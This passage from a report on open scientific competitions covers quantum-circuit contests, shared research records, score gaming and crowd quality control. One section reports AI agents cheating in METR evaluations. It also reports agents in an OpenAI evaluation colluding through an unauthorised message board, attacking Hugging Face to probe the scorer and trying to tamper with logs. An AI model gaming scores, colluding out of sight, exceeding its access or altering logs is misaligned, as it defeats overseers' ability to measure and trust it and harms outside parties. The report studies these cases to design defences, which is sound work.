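where *Q* is the largest number of qubits in use at any moment and *T* is the average number of Toffoli gates the circuit executes. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and such gates are expensive on a quantum computer that corrects its own errors. The organisers' starting circuit used 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 gates, for a score of 10.75 billion, and lower was better.

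A submission had to pass three checks on 9,024 test inputs:

1. *The answer is right.* The output is the correct sum of the two points.
2. *The workspace is clean.* Every qubit that held an intermediate value is back at 0. A leftover value would stay linked to the answer and ruin the rest of Shor's algorithm.
3. *No stray phase remains.* A quantum computer attaches a kind of sign, called a phase, to each possibility it is working on, and Shor's algorithm needs the wrong possibilities to cancel out. A stray phase would spoil the cancellation even if every output looked right.

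Simulating a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer is usually impractical. The organisers made it fast by allowing only certain kinds of operation, another case of restricting submissions so that a program can check them. The checker generated the test inputs from the submitted circuit, so nobody knew them before the design was fixed. Some contributors still found ways to get favourable inputs.

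### From 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion in eight weeks

By 26 July, more than a hundred participants and their AI agents had reduced the score by 86 per cent, to 1.496 billion. The best circuit used 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 gates. Long and colleagues count 826 entries up to then, of which the system accepted 412, rejected 253 and recorded 161 as failed. The acceptance rate of about half does not measure how many ideas worked, because contributors could test a circuit at home before sending it, and nobody counted the attempts they never sent.

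The most expensive step in adding two points is a division, and the project's history falls into three periods according to how the circuits carried it out:

| Period | Qubits at start and end | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,715 to 2,002 | Contributors kept the original division method and packed its intermediate values more tightly |
| 2 | 2,002 to 1,168 | A new method stored a compressed record of its decisions and replayed them |
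| 3 | 1,167 to 1,151 | A rebuilt version took larger steps, compressed the record further and loaded the known point only when needed |

The later methods divide using a variant of Euclid's algorithm for finding common factors. It shrinks two numbers by repeated subtraction and halving. The circuit must run backwards to clean up its workspace, so it has to record the outcome of each step. In the third period, a typical step had five possible outcomes. Storing each outcome separately takes three qubits, or nine for three steps. Three steps together have only 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, which fit into seven qubits because seven can represent 128. Storing the outcomes in groups of three reduced the record for the whole division from 783 qubits to 609.

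The idea behind the second period came from outside the competition. Other researchers had introduced the record-and-replay method for a different purpose, and André Schrottenloher published a version for adding points on curves a few days after the competition began. No submission used the method before his paper appeared, although the earlier work was already public. After it appeared, contributors' agents quickly implemented and refined the method. Maynard's sieve had similarly come to the prime-gap project from outside.

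Most accepted changes were far more modest. Long and colleagues classified 400 of them by main purpose and found that 244, or 61 per cent, removed redundant work, usually by shortening a calculation to the digits that could affect the result. Another 50 made better use of workspace, and only two replaced an algorithm. These figures show how often each kind of change occurred but are a poor guide to its value, since several rare changes to the structure coincided with unusually large drops in the score. The project needed both kinds, because it took dozens of small improvements after each new design to reach the better score that the design made possible.

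Long stretches with little progress often ended when someone other than the previous leader made an advance, sometimes a person who had just joined. The best-of-many calculation would lead us to expect this, because newcomers are less likely to share the leaders' habits. However, the record cannot establish the cause, because people chose their own tools and starting points, and no comparable group worked without AI agents or without access to the public circuits.

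### How far the result beats Google's circuit

Researchers at Google had earlier announced a circuit with a score of about 2.99 billion. They kept the design secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that they have such a circuit without seeing it. The best ECDSA.Fail score is half as large, but Long and colleagues, many of whom organised or took part in the competition, say the two scores are not strictly comparable.

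The main difference is that ECDSA.Fail's circuit adds a point known in advance, while Google's can add a point selected from a table according to a value held in qubits. The most efficient versions of Shor's algorithm need that ability, so Long and colleagues built a version of their best circuit that has it. It uses 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 gates, about 30 per cent more gates than the original, and gives a faulty result on 0.19 per cent of inputs. Its score, including an allowance for repeating failed runs, is 1.961 billion. That is still about a third below Google's figure, but the advantage is much smaller than the headline one.

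Other differences are harder to correct for. Google's numbers are upper limits, so its real circuit may be better, and the projects count gates and failures differently. The score also leaves out how many gates can run at once and the many extra qubits that error correction requires. Nobody has assembled the new circuit into a complete attack, which would need 28 such additions in a row. The competition found a very good circuit for the task it scored, but whether that circuit reduces the total resources an attack needs remains to be tested.

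### Designs that must first get worse

After 26 July a contributor submitted a circuit with a different division method, which decides whether to add or subtract by looking at only the last two binary digits of each number. It needed more qubits than the circuit it grew out of, but far fewer gates:

| | Qubits | Gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier circuit | 1,150 | 1,284,776 | 1.477 billion |
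| New method | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.259 billion |

If the contributor had first widened the circuit to 1,321 qubits and then removed gates gradually, the score would have been worse than before until the gate count fell below about 1,118,000, a reduction of 13 per cent. A version with 10 per cent fewer gates would have scored 1.53 billion and been rejected under the best-so-far rule. Someone therefore had to do most of the work privately before any of it could appear in the public record.

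Searching only by steps that improve the score is called *hill climbing*. A walker in fog who always goes uphill will reach the top of some hill, but may miss a much higher one across the valley. Some ECDSA.Fail participants dealt with this problem by telling their agents to rebuild a whole component and tolerate worse scores for a while. A team with plenty of time and computing power can do this more easily than someone with one free evening. That person would benefit most if others could see and finish a promising fragment of their work.

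The organisers helped by adding separate tracks for the fewest qubits and the fewest Toffoli gates. A design then stays in view if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Such designs form the *Pareto frontier*, and by 26 July it had eight members, including these:

| Qubits | Gates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 825 | 489,161,900 | 403.6 billion |
| 980 | 28,847,321 | 28.3 billion |
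| 1,133 | 1,460,511 | 1.655 billion |
| 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.496 billion |

By the single score, the circuit with 825 qubits is about 270 times worse than the best circuit and 38 times worse than the starting one. But it could be useful to someone whose machine has few qubits and plenty of time. Its designers produced it by improving a line of circuits that would have been ignored on the main leaderboard, and a later circuit needed only 813 qubits.

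Tracks also divide contributors' attention and give the organiser more results to check, so a dozen would probably be too many. They help only designs that lead on something the organiser chose to measure, so a half-built circuit that is worse on every measure has no place on any leaderboard, however good its idea. Long and colleagues suggest that future projects could also reward promising structural changes and carefully documented failures.

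### A shared record of failures and untested ideas

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip company NVIDIA that keeps a shared record in which every entry links to the earlier entries it builds on. An entry can be a good or bad result, an untested hypothesis, an observation or an attempt to repeat somebody else's result. ECDSA.Fail's contributors also wrote about failures when they chose to. Agora makes failures searchable in the same way as successes, and lists which claims nobody has checked and which promising results nobody has followed up.

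It also gives entries points according to what others do with them. A result earns 5 points for each entry that another account builds directly on it, 20 for a successful repetition, and 10 for a partial one. It loses 20 for a failed repetition. A result that three others have extended and a fourth has confirmed has 35 points. People earn no points by building on their own work, although the rule would not stop someone with several accounts from doing so.

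In the reported trial, 13 AI agents worked for nearly 12 days without a manager or assigned tasks. They had to set the 119.6 million internal numbers, or weights, of a small language model using 141 existing models, without training it on any text. The score measured how badly the model predicted text, so lower was better. The agents reached 1.899, compared with 3.39 for a model with random weights and about 1.0 for a conventionally trained model of similar size.

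The first attempt to be evaluated copied weights from other models and scored 4.68, worse than random. The agent published it with an explanation and half an hour later tried copying another model's predictions instead of its weights, which scored 2.52. Later agents cited failed experiments when choosing what to try. One such experiment had shown, for example, that doubling the number of short text fragments used to question the existing models made the result worse, so others could avoid repeating that test.

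The agents also posted 165 repetitions of 95 results and reported no failures. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because rerunning the same code on the same kind of machine should give the same number, and an agent that failed to reproduce a result may never have posted the attempt. Repetition of this sort can catch a false report, but not a fault in the score itself.

Nor did the full record keep the agents from crowding together. Of 1,124 scored entries, the first 18 achieved about 98 per cent of the total improvement, and most later work refined a single line of solutions. To measure such crowding, Agora sorts entries into clusters of similar ideas and calculates

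$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of entries in cluster *i*. Ten equally popular ideas give 10. If one idea takes 91 per cent of the entries and nine others take 1 per cent each, the result is about 1.6, so the group is pursuing little more than one idea.

On the sixth day the researchers found more than a third of all activity in one cluster. They added displays of crowded and neglected areas, and told eight of the agents to check the displays first and avoid any cluster with more than 30 per cent of the activity. Within hours, one of those agents had improved the record by changing a part of the model that others had mostly neglected. But the researchers introduced the displays and the instructions together, so it is unclear which of them helped. The apparent crowding also depended on how similar two entries had to be to share a cluster. With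 the system's usual setting, the largest cluster would have held only about 8 per cent of the activity.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether the shared record made the search faster. An organiser could find out by giving two similar groups the same problem and computing budget, and letting only one group see failures and untested ideas. Several pairs would be better than one, because a single lucky discovery can spread through a whole group.

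## Stopping contributors from gaming the score

Contributors who try thousands of changes will sooner or later find some that improve the score without improving the work. They need not be dishonest. Someone whose AI agent reports a better score overnight may have no idea where the gain came from. Contributors can exploit four things, and each kind of gaming leaves different traces:

| What contributors exploit | How it shows | What stops it |
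|---|---|---|
| The test inputs | The result gets worse on new inputs | Inputs that nobody can know until the submission is final |
| The score's tolerance for errors | Errors become more common as the score improves | Measuring the errors and charging for them in the score |
| The program that does the scoring | Nobody can reproduce the score on a clean computer | Keeping the scoring out of reach of submitted code |
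| Other contributors' work | Progress suddenly disappears, or useless entries flood in | Letting nobody overwrite accepted work |

### Drawing new tests until a circuit passes

ECDSA.Fail, the quantum-circuit competition, tested every submission on 9,024 inputs. The checker put each circuit through a hash function, which turns any file into a number that looks random, and generated the inputs from that number. Any change to the circuit changes the inputs completely. If the organisers had published a fixed list instead, contributors could have built circuits that worked on those inputs and failed on others. The same circuit always gets the same inputs, so anyone can repeat a test without trusting the organisers.

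The weakness is that some changes alter the tests a circuit faces without altering what it does. Flipping a qubit twice, for example, leaves it as it was and uses no Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive gates that the score counts. Long and colleagues describe a block of 48 such double flips, each of which can act on either of two qubits, so one circuit has 2^48, or about 281 trillion, equivalent versions. Contributors could test these versions privately and submit one that passed.

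Whether this works depends on how often the circuit makes mistakes. If it fails on a fraction *e* of all inputs, and the inputs behave like random ones, a version passes every test with probability

$$(1-e)^{9{,}024}$$

| Error rate | Chance that one version passes |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.192% | 1 in 34 million |
| 0.37% | 1 in 340 trillion |
| 1% | 1 in 2.4 × 10^39 |

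A circuit that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has no realistic chance of passing in any of its 281 trillion versions. At an error rate of 0.37 per cent, the odds that at least one version passes are only slightly better than even. But the best circuit at the end of July failed on 192 of 100,000 independently chosen inputs, an error rate of 0.192 per cent. At that rate, about 1 version in 34 million should pass. Trying that many is well within reach, especially since the search can drop a failing version at its first mistake, which comes after about 520 inputs on average. The true error rate is somewhat uncertain because the sample has only 192 failures, but even at the upper end of the plausible range, about 1 version in 400 million should pass.

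The organisers did not require perfect circuits, and earlier published designs also fail occasionally. But those designs fail on at most about 1 in 10,000 inputs, while the competition's best circuit fails on about 19 in 10,000.

### How much the errors were worth

Many of these mistakes come from deliberate attempts to make the circuit smaller. Contributors shortened comparisons between numbers and removed gates that rarely affect the answer. The circuit's central division also runs for a fixed number of steps, but a few inputs need more. Long and colleagues found that raising the number of steps from 258 to 261 reduced failures of this type from about 1 in 3,500 inputs to 1 in 35,000. If a circuit had no other errors, about one version in 13 would pass with 258 steps, and about three in four with 261. A contributor could therefore leave out three steps and save their gates by trying about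 a dozen more versions.

Searching harder buys surprisingly little beyond that. The largest error rate that a contributor can expect to hide is roughly

$$e \approx \frac{\ln(\text{versions tried})}{\text{number of tests}}$$

A contributor who tries a million versions can hide an error rate of about 0.15 per cent, and one who tries a billion can hide 0.23 per cent, so a thousand times as much computing raises the hidden error rate by only about half. The organiser can have a larger effect by adding tests, because doubling their number halves the error rate that the same search can hide.

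A lucky set of tests can also improve the score directly, because the gate count is an average over the test inputs and some inputs need fewer gates than others. Of the 400 accepted changes that Long and colleagues classified from source code, 19 (just under 5 per cent) did nothing of substance except search for favourable tests. About half of all the changes they audited combined new tests with a change to the circuit.

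To find out how much of the progress was real, they took 42 accepted submissions from across the competition and ran them all on the same 50,000 inputs. A circuit that sometimes fails has to run again, so they divided each score by the circuit's success rate. For the best circuit, using the results of the larger test, this gives

$$\frac{1.496\text{ billion}}{0.99808} \approx 1.499\text{ billion}$$

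The correction is about 0.2 per cent, compared with an overall reduction of 86 per cent. Long and colleagues conclude that the gains are real, and the evidence for the overall reduction is convincing. Their examination of the code also supports this, since most of the changes removed or rearranged parts of the circuit.

Some of the smaller steps are more doubtful. Over the 28 additions of a complete attack, an error rate of 0.192 per cent per addition grows to about 5 per cent. When Long and colleagues estimated the resources needed for a whole attack in this way, some apparent improvements shrank or became losses. Their comparison of the 42 submissions counted only wrong answers, whereas the test on 100,000 inputs also covered leftover values and stray phases. For the circuit with 825 qubits and the later record of 1.259 billion, they report only the 9,024 tests that came with the submission.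 Those two results need an independent test before anyone relies on them.

A future organiser could make the independent test part of the rules. The checker could generate the inputs from the submission and a number that nobody knows in advance, such as the next draw of a national lottery. Contributors could then no longer search for a lucky version before submitting, but anybody could still repeat the test afterwards. The organiser would also have to stop demanding a perfect result, because the best circuit would pass only once in 34 million attempts. It would make more sense to set a maximum error rate, test each circuit on 100,000 fresh inputs, and rank circuits by their score after correcting for failures.

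### Learning the answers from a public leaderboard

In a prediction contest the organiser keeps the correct answers secret, but every score on the leaderboard reveals a little about them. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and a contributor submits 100 sets of random answers. Most sets will score within a few points of 50 per cent. The contributor reverses every answer in the sets that scored below half, so that all 100 are slightly better than chance, and then takes the majority answer to each question. This combination will score about 60 per cent on the leaderboard, or about 79 per cent if the contributor starts with 1,000 random sets, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

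Contributors can also game the score in a milder way without meaning to, because they keep any change that raised their score, and some of those changes were only lucky. This is *overfitting*, or fitting the accidents of one set of data. In a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in data from particle collisions, one team was first on the public leaderboard but fell to eighth when the organisers revealed the results on data they had held back. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score. The final test worked as intended, since the winner had a solid lead on the held-back data.

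Many organisers limit how often people can submit or how many digits of the score they can see. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, argued that nobody understood very well how much protection such limits give, and proposed a method for which they could prove a guarantee. As *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) explains, the Ladder works like this:

1. The leaderboard keeps each participant's best score so far.
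2. When a new submission is better by a statistically significant margin, the participant sees its score, rounded.
3. Otherwise, the participant sees their old best score again.

In the example with 1,000 questions, a margin of three percentage points would block nearly all the useful information. If the first random set scored 50 per cent, only about 3 in 100 later sets would reach 53 per cent. After one did, the next would need at least 56 per cent, which happens by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts. The contributor would probably see the score change only once or twice in 100 submissions and could not tell which of the others were better than chance.

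Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against deliberate attacks and on real submissions from Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and found that the leaderboard remained useful. The Ladder guards against lucky scores, but it also keeps honest contributors from seeing small improvements. EinsteinArena's minimum-improvement threshold has the same drawback, although it guards against rounding differences instead.

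The protection also weakens if one person opens many accounts, because each account starts again from the bottom. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed to keep the leaderboard's error below ε is, apart from slowly growing factors, proportional to

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}$$

where *M* is the number of accounts. Someone with ten accounts forces the organiser to collect ten times as much data for the same accuracy. Halving the error takes eight times as much. An organiser who cannot tell whether 50 AI agents belong to 50 people or to one should probably plan for the worse case, or require some proof of identity.

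*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that Roelofs and colleagues studied many Kaggle contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though participants had repeatedly tested their models against the public data. The Higgs contest is consistent with this finding, since one prominent team dropped but the winner held up. *Overtuning* itself studies a related problem, in which a program tries many settings for a learning algorithm and keeps the one with the best test result. In about 40 per cent of runs, the program replaced a setting with one that did worse on fresh data, to varying degrees.

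The Kaggle result is reassuring about contests that work like Kaggle's, where the final ranking comes from data that participants have never been scored on. Someone who tunes an entry to the public leaderboard gains nothing in that ranking and may lose places. ECDSA.Fail had no such final test, and participants were competing for the public score itself. The final test may well be why Roelofs and colleagues found so little overfitting, so an organiser who dropped it because of their result could see more.

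Even a final test helps only if its data resemble the cases the organiser cares about. Anderson-Cook (2019), in *How to Host a Data Competition*, warns that without careful planning a winning entry may fit the supplied data so closely that it is useless for the underlying problem. She recommends comparing the entries after the contest on different types of case, which can reveal that the overall winner does badly on the hard ones. For example, a good overall score on Netflix's hidden test set could not show whether a team predicted ratings well for new customers unless somebody scored those predictions separately.

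### When an AI agent goes after the scorer

Contributors can also raise their scores by interfering with the program that calculates them. This is mainly a danger when they submit code, since a list of numbers can at worst exploit a mistake in the checker. ECDSA.Fail let contributors change the circuit but locked the evaluation program. Some entries in its archive nevertheless contain padding, groups of gates that cancel one another out. Padding changes the reported gate count without changing what the circuit does, so Long and colleagues had to exclude it to compare circuits fairly.

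AI agents make this kind of gaming harder to ignore. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, there were more than 100 coding tasks, and METR normally counts an attempt that breaks the rules as a failure. R&D World gives the results of three ways of treating those attempts:

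| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and attempts. Leaving out the cheating also removed data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the range is so wide. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but the company is unlikely to have wanted this result.

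An organiser should therefore decide how to treat cheating, and publish the rule, before the first submission arrives. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the organiser wants usable work, though it can understate what a contributor could have done honestly. The choice matters more under the best-so-far rule than in METR's test, because METR combined results from many tasks, whereas one undetected cheat is enough to take first place in a competition for a single record.

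A more serious case followed in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. In a short summary of the report, Greenblatt adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

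This happened in a company's internal evaluation, with no prize money or outside contributors, so we cannot infer from it how often agents in an open competition would behave this way. Still, keeping prizes small may not be enough to keep agents honest, since these agents had no prize to win. Organisers also cannot assume that agents will act independently just because each runs in its own sandbox.

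Several precautions follow for a competition that accepts code:

- Run the submission on one machine and calculate the score on another that the submission cannot reach. Only the answer should pass between them.
- Keep the logs where submitted code cannot change them.
- Run every new record again from a fresh copy, and recalculate its score with a second program that somebody else wrote.
- Have a person read the winning entry before announcing it. A sudden jump in the score deserves the closest reading, although the jumps that followed new division methods in ECDSA.Fail were genuine.
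- Tell contributors how the scoring works and give them somewhere to report a fault. Someone who finds a loophole should gain more by reporting it than by using it.

### Sabotage in the Shredder Challenge

In 2011 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $50,000 to the first team to answer questions about five shredded documents. A team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) put images of the scraps on a website where anyone could move and join them. UCSD says more than 3,600 people volunteered. They completed the first three puzzles in four days and moved the team up to second place.

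Volunteers often broke correct joins by accident. On the third puzzle, others repaired 79 per cent of these mistakes within two minutes and 94 per cent within an hour.

Some people deliberately destroyed other contributors' work. Over 38 hours, 342 people had made 39,299 moves on the fourth puzzle. One attacker destroyed nearly all their progress in 55 minutes with 416 moves, first scattering the pieces and then piling them on top of one another. In a smaller attack, one person broke 88 correct joins with 190 moves, and 16 volunteers needed 628 moves to restore 86 of them. The UCSD team blocked the attackers' accounts, but the attackers came back under new names. They used eight names in all, though judging by the records, there were probably only two attackers.

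The team twice took the site offline and restored an earlier version of the puzzle, which recovered most of the lost work but not the volunteers' enthusiasm. After the attacks, the crowd took roughly ten times as long to recover from a setback, and no new volunteers joined. The fourth puzzle was only about a tenth complete at the end, and UCSD finished sixth. Someone claiming to belong to a rival team sent an email describing the attacks and the site's weaknesses.

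The attackers had such an advantage because no program could reliably tell whether two scraps belonged together, so the site accepted every move, correct or destructive. In the ruler competition, by contrast, a saboteur can submit a thousand bad rulers without affecting the record. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (2013) analyses such contests as a game between rival teams and finds that the incentive to attack is strongest when an attack does a lot of damage. It argues that open participation suits problems where attackers can do little harm.

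The same work describes another DARPA contest, in which teams had to locate ten balloons. The winning team spent considerable effort weeding out false reports, some with faked photographs of people disguised as DARPA officials. The attackers in this contest could not destroy correct reports, but they could make them harder to find. Contributors to a competition with an automatic check could similarly flood the queue with entries, which is another reason to limit submissions from each account.

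The public record also needs protection, because a checker normally tests only solutions, not the accompanying notes. A rival could falsely report that a promising method had failed, and other people's agents might then avoid it for weeks. The organiser can require anyone who reports a failure to include the code and settings so that others can repeat the attempt. If contributors work on their own copies and can only add to the shared record, with every earlier version kept, nobody can wreck it as one person wrecked the work on the fourth puzzle in under an hour.

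## What to do when no fast check exists

The Shredder Challenge team could not protect its puzzle because no program could tell whether two scraps of paper belonged together. Many other projects lack such a program, so their organisers have to use weaker checks. The cheapest is to ask several people the same question. Having people correct one another's work costs more, and laboratory tests usually cost more still. A panel of experts can be the most expensive, because several busy people have to spend time on every submission.

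### Asking several people the same question

Suppose a nature reserve has 10,000 photographs from automatic cameras and wants to know which ones show a lynx. It pays online workers to answer yes or no, and each worker is right 80 per cent of the time. If three workers look at each photograph and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

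$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Three workers therefore reach 89.6 per cent, and five reach 94.2 per cent. The reserve can get the three-worker result for less by asking a third worker only when the first two disagree. This happens on 32 per cent of the photographs, so the reserve pays for 2.32 answers per photograph instead of 3.

The gain shrinks or disappears when workers make the same mistakes. A large house cat at dusk might look like a lynx to everybody. In this table each worker is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but some photographs fool everyone:

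| Workers per photograph | No photographs fool everyone | 10% fool everyone | 20% fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 80% |
| 101 | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |

In the last column the workers share all their mistakes, so adding a hundred workers does not make the vote more accurate. A vote can even be less accurate than a single worker. If only 40 per cent of workers recognise a difficult animal, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of five only 32 per cent. A vote shows what most workers believe, so the organiser needs some other reason to think that most of them are right. Five copies of the same AI model make poor voters, since the same photographs will probably fool them all.

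Voting also works only if answers can match. In the ESP Game, people label the same image separately, and a label counts only if they all give it. Allahbakhsh, Benatallah and colleagues point out in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2012) that this method suits simple tasks but would not work for an essay on a serious topic.

### Mixing in questions with known answers

The reserve can test its workers by mixing in photographs whose answers it already knows. If it uses ten and requires eight correct answers, about 5 per cent of people who guess will pass, but about a third of the workers who are right 80 per cent of the time will fail. With 20 photographs and a pass mark of 14, about 6 per cent of guessers will pass and only 9 per cent of the good workers will fail. The reserve should ask most of these questions early, before it has paid a bad worker for hundreds of answers. Daniel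 and colleagues cite a study in which requesters' ratings of a worker's first five tasks were enough to predict the worker's long-term quality.

Photographs with known answers tend to be easy. If the rangers choose pictures that they all agree on, a worker can get every one right and still mistake each cat at dusk for a lynx. It is better to include difficult photographs whose answers come from another source, such as a radio collar showing that a lynx passed the camera at that moment. The rangers also need many photographs with known answers, because workers may recognise a picture they have seen before or tell one another the answers.

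### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how reliable each person is when nobody knows the right answers. It uses the pattern of disagreements. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label the same 100 photographs:

| Pattern | Photographs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 47 |
| Ana disagrees with the other two | 11 |
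| Ben disagrees with the other two | 21 |
| Carla disagrees with the other two | 21 |

A simplified version of the method assumes that lynxes appear in half the photographs and that each worker is equally likely to miss a lynx or to see one that isn't there. It then works like this:

1. Treat the majority answer as correct for now. Ana is then right on 89 photographs, and Ben and Carla on 79 each.
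2. Use these figures to work out how probable each answer is. When Ana is alone, the case for her is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 and the case against her is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, so she has a 36 per cent chance of being right.
3. Score the workers again, with partial credit. Ana gets 0.36 of a point for each of those photographs, and Ben and Carla get 0.64.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

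By the third round, Ana's chance of being right when both others disagree with her has risen to about 50 per cent. The estimates settle at 95 per cent reliability for Ana and 70 per cent for each of the others, which raises that chance to 78 per cent. The reserve should therefore accept her answer on those 11 photographs. If the estimates are right, it can expect about 95 correct answers instead of the 89 from a simple majority.

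The method can detect this because Ana agrees with Ben on 68 photographs and with Carla on 68, while Ben and Carla agree on only 58. If their mistakes are independent, the best explanation is that Ana is usually right and the other two often make mistakes on different photographs. The full method also estimates how common lynxes are and a separate rate for each kind of mistake, because a worker who calls every animal a lynx never misses a lynx but mislabels every other animal.

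Independence matters even more here than in a simple vote. Suppose Ben and Carla secretly use the same app, which is right 70 per cent of the time. They now agree on all 100 photographs, and Ana still agrees with them on 68. The method gives Ben and Carla an accuracy of 100 per cent and Ana only 68 per cent. A few difficult photographs with known answers would expose the mistake.

### Finding, fixing and approving as separate jobs

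There is no single right way to edit a paragraph, so workers cannot simply vote on the answer. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes an addition to Microsoft Word that sends text to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, and reports that roughly 30 per cent of the results of such open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One corrected a single letter in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much, like the worker who was asked to reword a phrase and inserted ten synonyms.

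Their procedure, Find-Fix-Verify, gives the work to three separate groups:

1. *Find.* Ten workers mark passages that need attention. The system keeps a passage if at least two of them marked it.
2. *Fix.* Between three and five other workers each rewrite a passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can change only the marked part.
3. *Verify.* Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites. Nobody who wrote one may take part.

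Separating the first two jobs matters because a lazy worker who can choose which error to fix will choose the easiest. When the system assigns the passage, that worker has to fix a harder one.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the procedure on five texts with 49 errors in spelling, grammar and style. The workers found 33 of them and corrected 29, while Word's checker found 15. Word and the workers tended to notice different errors, and together they found 82 per cent of the errors. Almost half of the proposed corrections were ungrammatical, but the vote usually picked a good one. The four errors that the workers found but didn't correct were all in passages with another error, and the workers had fixed only the more obvious one.

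The results were weaker when the task was to shorten a text. Of 126 suggested cuts and rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these but also removed 15 good ones, so the share of bad suggestions fell only from 29 to 20 per cent. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The proofreading test supports this, but in that test the voters only had to pick the best of several options. In the shortening task they had to approve or reject each suggestion separately, which is harder, and they missed about half of the ungrammatical ones.

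Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. It took about two minutes of work but more than 18 minutes of waiting for workers to accept the tasks. Every worker was paid, including those whose edits nobody used. As with any split problem, the pieces may not fit together. This happened in one technical text, where two workers shortened different parts of the same sentence.

### Making recruiters responsible for reports

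Sometimes a person can establish the truth, but only with effort. In DARPA's balloon contest, the winning team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received 186 reports, of which 124 were false. The team paid people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons. *Making crowdsourcing more reliable* (2012), a statement from the University of Southampton, gives an example in which the finder received $1,000, the person who recruited the finder received $500, and that person's recruiter received $250.

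Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, propose that recruiters should also check the reports of the people they recruit. A recruiter who passes on a false report pays a penalty. If a check costs *c* and a fraction *q* of reports are false, an unchecked report costs the recruiter *q* times the penalty on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

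$$\text{penalty} \ge \frac{c}{q}$$

In the balloon contest, two thirds of reports were false (*q* = 2/3), so if a check cost $20, a penalty of $30 would have been enough to make the recruiter check. If only one report in a hundred were false, the penalty would have to be $2,000, because otherwise the recruiter would skip the check and risk it.

Recruiters must also earn enough to make taking part worthwhile. If one report in three is true, a recruiter makes three checks on average for each true report, so that report must earn the recruiter at least $60. Naroditskiy and colleagues prove that halving the reward at each step, as the winning team did, minimizes the total reward among schemes in which people pass a fixed share of their reward up the chain.

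This is a mathematical result, and the work does not show that real recruiters would behave this way. It assumes that a check always gives the right answer and costs everyone the same, and that false reports do not depend on the incentives. A saboteur with several accounts could be both the recruiter and the reporter. The organiser must also be able to collect the penalty from strangers, perhaps by holding a deposit, and must eventually learn whether a report was true, which is possible for a balloon sighting but not for an opinion about a novel.

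### A quick score before a slow laboratory test

Other projects have a reliable test that is too slow or expensive to use on everything. In the online game Foldit, players design proteins, and the program estimates the energy of each shape as they play. Shapes with lower energy score higher because the protein is more likely to hold them. But only a laboratory test can show whether the protein works.

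Many of these designs are *binders*, proteins meant to attach to a target such as part of a virus. Foldit's *Competition results for influenza HA binder design* reports that players in a competition produced good designs at almost triple the usual rate. But the designs were judged before any laboratory test, and the scientists planned further analysis before choosing which to make. Foldit's *Experiment results for MERS-CoV binders* puts the success rate of such experiments at around 0.1 per cent, mainly because proteins do not fold exactly as intended. At that rate, an organiser would need to test about 3,000 designs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works.

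Newer methods do much better. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* (Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition called Bits to Binders. Teams from 42 countries designed proteins to help engineered immune cells recognise CD20, a protein on the surface of some human cells. The organisers put all 12,000 designs into such cells and tested them together. Of these designs, 707 (5.9 per cent) made the cells multiply when CD20 was present. Individual teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 per cent.

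Adaptyv Bio, a company that tests proteins, has run several competitions of its own. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gives the organisers' counts for designs made from scratch:

| Target protein | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 94 | 36 | 38% |
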